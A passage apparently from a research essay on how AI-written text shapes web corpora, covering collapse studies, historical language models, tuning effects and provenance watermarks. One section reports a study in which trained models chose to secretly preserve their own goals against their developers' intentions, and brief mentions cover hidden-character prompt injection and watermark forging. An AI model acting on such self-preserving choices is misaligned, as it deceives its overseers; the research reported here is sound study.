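The guarantee for accumulated data assumes that nobody selects the synthetic text with a bias. Qiao and colleagues examined the effects of biased selection, such as when a hospital or bank has little real data of its own and keeps only the generated examples that most resemble that data.

In their model, each generation produces a batch of points, keeps those closest to a fixed target and adds them to the pool. The average approaches the target and the variance approaches zero, even though every earlier point, including the real data, stays in the pool. The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then very slowly. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a tenth of the variance would remain after 100 generations and a hundredth after 10,000.

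This is a more serious problem for AI-curated records than loss by chance, because developers nearly always select their data. A quality filter that favours text resembling explanations and chatbot replies acts somewhat like a fixed target. The match is loose because developers filter millions of new human pages along with the synthetic ones, and the human pages keep adding variety that the model of Qiao and colleagues lacks. Qiao and colleagues also show that, in theory, the harm disappears if the selector compares text with the whole population instead of one part of it. As a practical substitute, they had several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data, which reduced the loss of diversity.

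Developers can also try to recognise synthetic text and ignore it. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models this as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language, defined here as a set of valid strings, and reveals examples one at a time. A generator succeeds if, after some point, everything it produces is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also feed the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

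The effect of replay depends on what the generator has to guarantee. If it must succeed after the same number of examples for every language, replay does no harm, because the generator can restrict its early outputs and then ignore any example that matches something it produced before. If the number of examples may depend on the language, replay makes some otherwise solvable problems unsolvable. Racca and colleagues liken their successful strategies to data cleaning and watermarking, and their negative results show that such strategies cannot always work.

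However, the game doesn't penalize omission. A generator wins if it produces new, valid sentences about parking forever, even if it never mentions hospitals. The results therefore concern whether a model can avoid learning its own errors, which matters for accuracy but has little bearing on the roofer.

### The same loop through web search

A chatbot that searches the web can end up reading its own writing, even before anyone trains a new model. It answers a question from pages it finds, someone publishes the answer as an article, and a later search finds that article. Answering from retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

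The experiment used 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as which video games are best or how to improve one's personal brand, along with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles that became sources for the next round. A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, if the answers had no names to compare, when every pair checked said essentially the same thing.

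Of Druck and Smith's 1,528 simulations, 1,216 ended in collapse. In the most realistic design, the original pages stayed available and a search tool chose what the model read. Even so, in the largest test of this design, the share of named-thing questions that had collapsed rose from 7 to 74 per cent. When they added none of the model's own articles, there was no collapse.

In one design, 23 per cent of questions about named things had collapsed after the model's own article replaced just one of the original pages, compared with 29 per cent when its articles replaced all of them. The models cited their own articles 39 per cent of the time, other AI-written pages 9 per cent and human-written pages 7 per cent. Their own articles answered the question more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own almost three times as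 often.

These results show both kinds of loss. When Druck and Smith repeated the Twitch question nine times, different streamers survived each time, which looks like chance. Names that appeared in only a few of the initial answers dropped out very often. Even names that appeared in all ten disappeared in 7 to 10 per cent of cases. The models' preference for their own articles sped up the process.

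The simulations leave out much of what happens on the web, since no person publishes anything new and the model's article always answers exactly the next question. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which has a tool for tracking prompts and so presumably a commercial interest in how AI answers form. They say they have not proved that RAG collapse is already happening. They classified 43 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, but could not tell how many came from ChatGPT's own answers. In their tests, other AI-written pages had no special influence.

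Models from different companies may also converge. Wang and colleagues gave small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, each model read half the pool and added one sentence on the prospects of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, the pool was 90 per cent synthetic and the models' three latest sentences were nearly identical, all mentioning mainstream adoption, a growing user base and "market volatility and security concerns". Some of the convergence may simply come from reading more of the same material, since each model went from reading about ten posts per round to about a hundred.

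Loops of this kind are easier to undo than collapse in training, because they don't change the model itself. Once the search tool stops returning the model's own articles, the human pages may still be online to find. But many people will already have read the narrower answers, and some will have repeated them in their own writing, which a detector of AI writing would not flag. Answers to a question like why the town closed the footbridge have hardly any variety to lose, because the search finds only one summary from the start.

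### Evidence from models in use

Frontier models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread to about a quarter of web pages, and they are now much better at mathematics, programming and science than the models of 2022. This is strong evidence against late collapse, in which output stops resembling human writing. The theory also gives good reasons to expect models to avoid it, because developers keep old data, people publish new pages every day, and training samples are enormous. Many developers now add synthetic text on purpose and get better results, at least on the tests they use.

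Those tests mostly measure capabilities such as proving theorems, writing working programs and making correct diagnoses. A developer can raise the scores by adding mathematics and code to the corpus. A model could pass all of the tests and still be worse than its predecessor at describing what it is like to depend on a footbridge. Better benchmark scores therefore don't rule out early collapse, which affects only the tail of the distribution. They aren't evidence for it either, and none of the experiments described here measured early collapse in a commercial model trained on the actual web.

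Researchers could test for the loss of rare cases by training three models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One would be trained on a Common Crawl snapshot from before 2022, another on a 2026 snapshot, and the third on the 2026 snapshot without the pages that a detector flags as AI-written. They would then test all three on human writing that has never been online, such as newly digitised letters and oral histories, grouped by how rarely each subject appears on the web. If the unfiltered 2026 model does worse than the filtered one on rare subjects but equally well on common ones, AI text is reducing what models learn about rare subjects.

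The older snapshot would show how much had changed for other reasons, such as people moving from personal websites to social media. Detectors miss some AI-written pages and wrongly remove some human-written ones, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. Small models would be enough for a first result, but if larger models amplify collapse, as Xie and Hu report, finding no difference in small models would not rule out an effect in larger ones.

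## What models learn about people from an incomplete record

Researchers can measure several kinds of learning about people in a model. The first is factual knowledge, such as what happened in a given year and who took part. The second is the range of opinions and ways of speaking the model can reproduce, which may be wide or narrow. The third is its default assumptions about how people behave, which affect its answers when a question doesn't specify the person. The same corpus can be good for one of these and bad for another. A model trained on summaries of fifty footbridge hearings might correctly list which bridges closed but be unable to write what a resident would say at the next hearing.

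A model's default assumptions are the easiest to miss because nobody asks for them. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six current models rated 702 historical texts for warmth and tended to rate them too high. The size of the error changed steadily with the date of the text, and removing explicit dates made almost no difference. The study attributes this to present-day expectations that the models apply to texts from any period. Those expectations could come from pretraining or from the later training that turns a model into a friendly assistant.

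To measure how a gap in the record affects a model, researchers have to know what is missing, which is hard for the web of 2026. The nearest available experiment is the historical language model, which developers train from scratch on text from before a fixed date. Historians know a good deal about who could write and publish in 1900, and a historical model learns almost entirely from the writing of such people. The comparison is loose because these gaps come from illiteracy, poverty and the choices of publishers and librarians, not from AI.

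### talkie and the 1913 model

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff follows US copyright law, under which works up to the end of 1930 are in the public domain.

The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and arithmetic. The twin did better on factual knowledge, but its lead roughly halved when the team removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from poor scans and a different mix of subjects.

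A record can survive as scans and still be partly lost to a model. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with equal computing. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes, but the researchers found that they tend to insert modern facts. An archive transcribed with these tools would be an AI-curated record that is easier to read than the old scans but slightly wrong about the period.

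*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, and 97.68 per cent of them come from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections, which lean towards American publications. Most of the rest is British. The records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, are one of the few sources in the corpus where servants, shopkeepers and pickpockets speak in something like their own words, but they make up only 0.07 per cent of the tokens.

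Cleaning may have reduced the amount of speech further. Luo and colleagues deleted every paragraph of fewer than 100 characters from the Harvard books to remove scanning artifacts. Novelists often put a line of dialogue in its own short paragraph, so the rule probably removed a lot of dialogue.

The researchers tested both models on historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right year and at least one accurate detail that was not in the question. For events before its cutoff, talkie's chat version was correct 34.5 per cent of the time, and the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2 per cent. The test used only events that Google's Gemini could also describe, so it measures how much of what people now consider important appears in the old books. It can't detect what the books recorded but later generations forgot.

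Luo and colleagues also asked TypewriterLM what certain words meant. It defined "train" as a line of railway cars, but it defined "matches" as the act of matching things in competition and didn't mention the matches people used every day to light stoves. The researchers call these probes preliminary, and a differently worded question might have produced the other meaning. Still, matches are a plausible example of an object that was common in daily life but less prominent in books.

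### Whose voices the old sources lack

All these corpora favour people who could write, get published and have their work preserved. Luo and colleagues say their corpus has no historical records from English-speaking regions outside the United States and Britain, and no sources in other languages. The talkie corpus is broader because it includes newspapers and court decisions, but it is also almost entirely in English, and a court decision gives the judge's account of a dispute rather than, say, a tenant's.

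Some gaps have trivial causes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, drawn mostly from periodicals. The Polish National Library has the best collection of the period's press, but its server blocked access to the text when Kocur was collecting in the summer of 2026, so the corpus contains none of that collection's text. A clean-up rule that removed lines with too few alphabetic words also thinned out tables and price lists, from which a historian might learn what a household could afford.

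Kocur warns that the resulting models repeat antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These models have correctly learned that people in the period published such things. But many Polish Jews wrote in Yiddish or Hebrew, which a Polish-language corpus leaves out almost by definition. A model can therefore learn far more about a group from its enemies than from its members.

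This kind of archival silence is hard to notice from a model's answers, because a model that learned about a group from hostile sources can still give detailed, confident replies. If the group were missing from the record altogether, the replies might be vague enough to make a user suspicious.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. It proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. For the Polish models, the lowest rung would be a claim that certain antisemitic phrases occur in the surviving periodicals. A claim about how the press discussed Jews is harder to support, and one about what Poles believed is harder still. Some developers of historical models broadly agree. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth,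 2025), by the team behind the Ranke-4B family of models, describes them as condensations of "historically contingent archives" that may reproduce colonial hierarchies.

### Speaking from a specific viewpoint

Even published writers disagreed with each other, and a model could blend them into one average voice. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Chronologic* with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors because a model might have memorised their words. They also looked for texts with less common perspectives, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

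Each question comes with a description of the context. One asks what Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, would have said in 1922 about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an 1882 colonial commission that credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model that can only imitate the style of old writing has no way to choose between them.

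The researchers scored models in two ways. For models with public weights, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers and used versions of Claude to compare these with the authentic text. On harder questions, Claude also compared them with a range of weaker answers, and the researchers set the scale so that another authentic answer would average 90. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

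| Model | Scoring method | Filling in missing text | Writing in role | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin, base version | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie, chat version | Written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Written answers | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written answers | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
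| GPT-6 Astra | Written answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are the most useful because the two models differ mainly in their training text. talkie did better in every category, so the record does affect which answers a model rates as likely. But much of its lead may come from style. Underwood and colleagues note that a model trained on web prose can assign a low probability to a long, authentic Victorian answer just because of how it is written. The twin might therefore have learned Basu's position and still rate a wrong answer in modern English as more likely.

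When the models wrote their own answers, the large commercial ones did far better, although they had also learned from modern text. They are much bigger than talkie, can reason before answering, and were presumably trained on many old books and what later historians wrote about them. A model can therefore imitate the past without being trained on a restricted record. The commercial models also used the context. With the wrong descriptions, GPT-5.4's score for writing in role fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

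Even the best models scored nearly 20 points below authentic text when writing in role. They usually got the date right, but they exaggerated whatever makes the past seem strange. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters said "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women became excessively pious. This may be partly because later generations wrote more about Victorian piety than about ordinary Victorian conversation. If so, models of the 2040s may similarly exaggerate whatever later writers find most remarkable about people today.

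The benchmark itself is limited by which records survive. Underwood and colleagues say that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that testing a model of people chosen at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different benchmark.

### Talking to "1930"

Readers may take a historical model for something closer to a person. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Breen, 2026) invites readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how such a conversation affects people by randomly assigning 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted the model's moral judgements on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women who take paid jobs.

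Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group. A session of about 22 minutes with a model built from old publications lowered participants' opinion of people from that time, at least for the few minutes until the second rating.

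It is unclear whether the new opinion is more accurate. GPT-5.5 and talkie took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects, but all twelve were contested moral questions, where past views are likely to differ most from today's. Eight of the subjects came from old Gallup polls, the earliest from 1936, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The test is too small to show whether talkie represents public opinion, and some of the polls were taken decades after talkie's cutoff.

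The experiment also reduced each model's range of answers to one. The researchers sampled each model's answer to a question 25 times with randomness and once without, then chose one answer for participants to predict. This made scoring possible, but participants saw only one answer about spanking children, even though talkie had produced answers on both sides.

Yakura and colleagues describe a historical model as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved", not a person sampled from the past. They acknowledge that talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability, and suggest comparing it with its modern twin in future. Even so, their results show that a gap in a corpus can affect people as well as the model. Those who question a chatbot about a period may come away with a changed view of everyone who lived then, including those who left no writing.

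### Changing how a corpus portrays a group

Historical corpora differ from modern ones in many ways, so researchers can't use them to tell which missing or added texts changed a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied only how the training text portrayed AI systems. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on roughly 550 billion tokens, and asked each version how it would act as an AI assistant in difficult situations. In one example, the assistant is designing its own successor and must choose between following its developers' goals and secretly preserving its own. The table gives the share of cases in which each version chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against its developers' intentions.

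| Text used in training | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs behave well | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents described situations like those in the article questions, but none covered the textbook questions. Therefore, only the good examples had an effect beyond the cases they described.

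Some of the effect survived later training. All four versions went through the same further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so the effect of a portrayal can reverse. Good examples added only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training worked nearly as well as those added throughout. This supports the suspicion that the synthetic text developers add late in training matters more than its small share suggests.

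This is good evidence that a model's expectations about a kind of agent depend on how its corpus portrays that agent, and that a small amount of text can change them considerably. The second row of the table is closest to an archival silence. Removing most discussion of AI gave the model different expectations rather than none, presumably based on the remaining text.

None of this shows what happens when a corpus portrays people differently. Tice and colleagues changed text about AI and then asked the model to act as an AI, so the model applied the portrayal to itself, which is a different task from predicting how a roofer will behave. Their blocklist flagged only 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas nearly every document in a corpus reveals something about people, so an extra 1 per cent of text about people might have far less effect. The added text was also unusually concentrated,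 with about 2,800 invented documents of each kind for every article question. The questions offered only two choices, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version.

By analogy, a model whose training data mostly mentions residents in sentences like "residents expressed concerns" might write residents who do little besides express concerns. The experiment makes this conjecture more plausible, but researchers would have to vary how the training data portrays residents to test it.

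### How later training narrows the range of voices

A corpus can contain many voices that a finished assistant rarely uses. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it to follow instructions and answer consistently and helpfully. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this further training makes a model worse at imitating people.

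They describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. If *c* is the conversation so far, *u* is the next remark and *z* is the kind of person who might be speaking, then for a finite list of speakers

*p*(*u* | *c*) = Σ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) × *p*(*z* | *c*)

How often a remark comes up depends on how common each kind of speaker is and how likely that kind of speaker is to make it. Suppose 5 per cent of speakers at footbridge hearings have a sick relative, and a tenth of their remarks mention the hospital. If nobody else mentions it, the hospital comes up in 0.5 per cent of all remarks. A model trained on a record that includes only a fifth of these speakers would mention it in about 0.1 per cent of its remarks. But a model trained on all of them might mention it just as rarely if its developers later trained it to speak as one agreeable assistant.

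Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their tuned versions on conversations from Reddit, two collections of chatbot logs and two sets of dialogues in which people work on a task together. Each model generated a person's next turn eight times. The researchers scored how closely these turns matched what people had written, with a score of 1 meaning that the two collections of text were statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit and the chatbot logs, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their tuned versions scored substantially lower. On Reddit, the tuned versions' eight turns were also more alike than the base models' were, in both wording and meaning.

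In one travel-planning task, the "user" had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of Covid. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the human and the base model each replied that they were fine. The tuned model said it was fine and immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the task, tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. If a planner used such a model to rehearse a public hearing, the simulated residents would likely raise their concerns faster than real residents do.

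One exception was Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family. In a test of how conversations are structured, its tuned versions were about as close to people as the base versions, or closer. The researchers used a short, plain instruction to make the tuned models play a user, and a more elaborate prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Tuned models seem to recognise realistic speech better than they produce it. When Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate turns and a tuned model choose among them, the results were almost as varied as the base model's own. The reasoning models in *Chronologic* rejected their own poor answers 71 to 84 per cent of the time when shown them next to authentic ones. Tuning therefore doesn't necessarily erase what a model has learned about human variety, even when the model's writing no longer shows it.

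But a score of 0.97 against Reddit means only that a base model writes like people on Reddit. Kang and colleagues say that the argument that base models approximate human speech depends on the corpus being representative. They also note that the biases of web corpora are poorly understood, and leave open which groups are missing. Base models, like tuned ones, are also poor at imitating people with less knowledge than the models have. Both make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do.

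### Telling a gap in the record from an effect of training

The two causes need different remedies. If the corpus lacks the words of people like the roofer, someone has to find and add them. If later training suppresses those words, the developer can change that training, or a user may be able to bring them back with a better prompt.

An outsider who sees only a finished assistant often can't tell whether it leaves something out because it never learned it or because tuning suppressed it. GPT-5-mini, for example, rarely mentioned personal experience in the *DOCKET* experiment, but it has been through both pretraining and tuning, and outsiders have no base version to compare it with. Facts helped GPT-5 more than instructions did, which suggests that it lacked information, though facts in a prompt might also move a tuned model away from its usual voice.

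If a model doesn't mention something, its corpus may still have contained it. talkie's base version passed only 2.9 per cent of the questions about events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5 per cent for the chat version. The chat version's extra training, mostly on material such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, along with practice conversations, is unlikely to have introduced so many events for the first time. The base model had probably learned about most of them but was bad at answering questions, so further training can reveal knowledge as well as hide voices.

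It can also add things that were never in the historical record. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. They accept that feedback from a modern AI makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. If talkie seems oddly brisk for 1930, Claude's feedback is a more likely cause than the newspapers it learned from.

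When an early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Luo and colleagues searched its training corpus and traced the answer to a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The date filter had missed the volume because the series began in 1789. Researchers with access to a model's corpus can use the same method to check whether a voice missing from the model's answers appeared in the corpus, and how often, but few outsiders can search the corpus of a leading commercial model.

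An experiment could separate the causes more directly by varying both at once. Researchers would train one base model on full transcripts of public meetings and another on AI summaries of the same meetings, keeping the rest of the corpus the same. They would then give a copy of each model the same assistant training and ask all four versions to write what residents might say at a new hearing. Differences between the two base models would come from the record, and differences between a base model and its tuned version would come from the assistant training. The two effects might also interact. If assistant training made both models' answers equally bland, full transcripts would do little for users of the finished product until developers also changed the training.

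Neither approach can reveal what nobody kept, such as the audio of the footbridge hearing. The gap in the Polish corpus is easier to study because the missing periodicals still exist. By November 2026, anyone could download the National Library's public-domain text without a login, and Kocur's whole set of models had cost only about $104 to train. Somebody could now add the missing periodicals, retrain the models and measure how the gap had affected them.

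## What provenance standards can and cannot show

When a model meant to represent 1913 referred to a law from 1964, TypewriterLM's developers could explain the answer by tracing it to one volume in the corpus. Provenance includes this kind of link to a source, and for archivists it also includes the activity that produced a record and the other records around it. Technical standards for AI text capture only part of this. They can help a developer recognise a page that a model wrote, but they rarely show what the model left out.

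### What a "made by AI" label omits

If the town had accurately labelled its footbridge summary "made by AI", a historian would still want to know which version of which model wrote it, who chose the length, and whether the clerk changed anything. The neighbouring records matter as much. A historian couldn't tell from the summary alone whether the council had made up its mind in March, as the heckler shouted, but could look for the March agenda and the engineer's report in the town's files.

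Archivists have also widened their idea of who makes a record. Tom Nesmith, a Canadian archival scholar, discussed the journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Steinbruck wrote the words, but he took the practice of writing on bark from Aboriginal communities, and he had married an Aboriginal woman. A family then looked after the journal, and editors and translators turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. The label "Written by Steinbruck" would be correct but would leave out most of this history. Labeling the summary "Made by AI" similarly leaves out the vendor who designed its format, the administrator who set the retention rule and the fourteen residents who spoke.

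In machine learning, provenance usually means only where a dataset came from and who holds the rights to it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, traces sources largely to settle licensing questions. For the footbridge page, that search would end at the town, which presumably owns the text on its website. The roofer has no copyright in the phrase "concerns about access", so the list of sources would leave him out, as the summary does.

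### How Content Credentials bind a history to a file

The best-known technical standard is Content Credentials, from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose the vendor of the town's assistant used it to sign every summary. The software would first record statements about the file, called assertions, such as that an AI model created it at a certain time from a certain transcript. It would then compute a hash of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.

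Next, the software would list the assertions and the hash in a "claim" and sign the claim with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority ties that key to the vendor. C2PA (2026) calls the package of assertions, claim and signature a "manifest" in version 2.3 of its specification. If the clerk later edited the file in a program that supports the standard, the program would add a new manifest and keep the old one.

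A reader's software checks the file by testing the signature against the certificate, confirming that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and recomputing the hash. If everything matches, the reader knows that the vendor signed these statements about this exact text and that nobody has altered either since.

Provenance standards offer a strong but narrow guarantee. A false statement with a valid signature passes every test. C2PA says its specifications should establish only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad". The reader has to decide whether to trust the signer. Creators may also leave information out, and the standard allows people to remove an assertion later if they declare the removal. Archivists similarly put a withdrawal slip in a file to show that a document has been removed.

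Some researchers doubt that C2PA's guarantee is strong enough even for its intended purpose. Golaszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

Programs often discard the manifest when they save, convert or upload a file. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy in an online repository, which software can search using a watermark in the file or a fingerprint computed from it. A historian in 2060 could recover a lost manifest this way only if someone had kept the repository running.

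### Credentials in plain text

Text is a difficult case because people often copy it out of files. C2PA announced support for plain text in February 2026 as part of version 2.3. The software company Encypher describes version 2.4's three methods in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can carry the manifest, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers don't display. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment. For text with no such structure, software can append the manifest as invisible characters. Encypher wrote the text specification and sells related services, so it has an interest in the method's success.

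The invisible characters are variation selectors. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, provides 256 of them so that software can choose between forms of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so one selector can represent one byte. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a summary with perhaps 3,600 visible ones. Software removes the invisible characters before hashing the text. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements this method, the specification recommends it only where no other method is feasible.

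The method survives copying and pasting if the clerk copies the whole text. If the clerk copies only the middle three paragraphs, the invisible characters at the end of the original are left behind. If the clerk copies everything and then corrects a misspelt street name, the manifest survives but the hash no longer matches. A reader can then tell that the text has changed, but not whether the change was to the street name or the vote.

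Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, argue that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for using these characters. The committee had already shown little enthusiasm for a proposal for two special characters to mark AI text, partly because such characters can disrupt search and other text processing. Website operators also have a security reason to delete invisible characters, since attackers can use them to send hidden instructions to a chatbot.

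### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark avoids these problems because it consists of the visible words. The best-documented example in commercial use is SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). A language model produces text by drawing one token at a time from a list of possible tokens, each with a probability, and SynthID-Text slightly alters the draw.

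In a simplified version, a secret key and the previous four tokens together give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The software draws two candidates using the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. If the candidates are different tokens, at least one scores 1 in three cases out of four. If both draws happen to produce the same token, its chance of scoring 1 is only a half. With *c* as the chance that the draws coincide, the kept token scores 1 with probability

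3/4 − *c*/4

Averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark, so the watermark need not make the writing worse. The real system runs a knockout tournament with many rounds and new scores in each. When Google tried it on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, users' ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

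To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Text from another source should average about 0.5. If *c* is 0.6, watermarked text should average 0.6. The footbridge summary has about 800 tokens, so the standard deviation of its average is 0.5/√800, or 0.018. If watermarked, the summary should average more than five standard deviations above 0.5, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in ten million cases. But the sentence "residents expressed concerns about access" is far too short to test. Names, dates and vote counts contribute almost nothing, because few other tokens are plausible there and *c* is close to 1.

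Editing weakens the signal quickly. Each score depends on five tokens, so it survives only if all five do.

| Tokens replaced at random | Scores that survive | Expected average | Standard deviations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.600 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.559 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.517 | 1.0 |

The doctors at Davis changed a median of 9 per cent of the words in their AI-written notes. This watermark would probably survive that much editing, especially since real edits tend to come in clusters. A thorough rewrite would remove it, and would also remove the real system's watermark, though more rounds make that signal stronger than the one in this example.

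Tests of related watermarks had similar results. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that a watermark was still detectable after people had paraphrased the text, but the detector needed 800 tokens on average, the length of the entire footbridge summary. Deliberate attacks are more effective. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could spend less than $50 learning how a watermark works, then remove or forge it with an average success rate above 80 per cent. A content farm might have a reason to do this, unlike a town clerk.

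Watermarks have a great advantage over the detectors that researchers use to estimate AI's share of the web, because a developer can calculate a watermark's false-positive rate and set it in advance. But each provider has its own watermark key, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

### How widely tools and platforms use the marks

C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That figure does not measure how many files carry credentials or how many readers see them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real. The same year, *Missing the Mark*, by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, found adequate watermarking in only a minority of 50 widely used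 image generators.

Both tests predate the EU's marking rules, and neither included text. Provenance marks probably survive less often in text, since a platform that discards a video file's credentials is unlikely to preserve invisible characters in a pasted paragraph.

### Following a signed summary into a corpus

Suppose the assistant signs the footbridge summary, appends the manifest in invisible characters and watermarks the words. The clerk then pastes the full text into the town's website, whose software links to the manifest from the page's code. The table shows what would probably happen to each kind of evidence.

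| Step | Invisible manifest | Link to manifest | Watermark | Web address and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk posts the text | Survives if the website keeps the characters | Added here | Survives | Added here |
| Common Crawl copies the page | Survives | Link survives, but probably not the file behind it | Survives | Survive |
| Developer extracts the text | May survive | Lost | Survives | Survive if stored with the text |
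| Developer cleans the text | Probably lost | Lost | Survives | Survive if stored with the text |
| Another model rewrites the page | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Survive if stored with the text |
| Model trains on the page | Lost | Lost | A faint trace at most | Survive only in the developer's files |

The credential could even keep the summary out of the corpus if the page has little other text, because one common cleaning rule rejects pages whose words average more than ten characters. The summary's 600 words contain about 3,000 letters, but software that counts the credential's 5,000 invisible characters as part of the last word would calculate an average of more than thirteen.

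The web address and capture date are the crudest evidence in the table and among the most durable. Common Crawl records both, and a researcher can use them to trace a line in a corpus back to the archived page, where the link and any visible label may still be intact. Developers can preserve the address and date without cryptography by keeping two extra fields with each text.

The watermark is the only evidence carried in the text itself. A developer who had the providers' detection tools could test each page before training and exclude, count or give less weight to any that are watermarked. The test is unlikely to work once another model has paraphrased the page, as in *Recycling the Web*. If that second model adds its own watermark, the page will carry that mark instead of one from the assistant that summarised the meeting.

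A watermark in the training text may even leave a trace in the new model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected training on watermarked text with high confidence when it made up as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. This can show that a model learned from another model's output, but not that it learned about the footbridge from the town's website.

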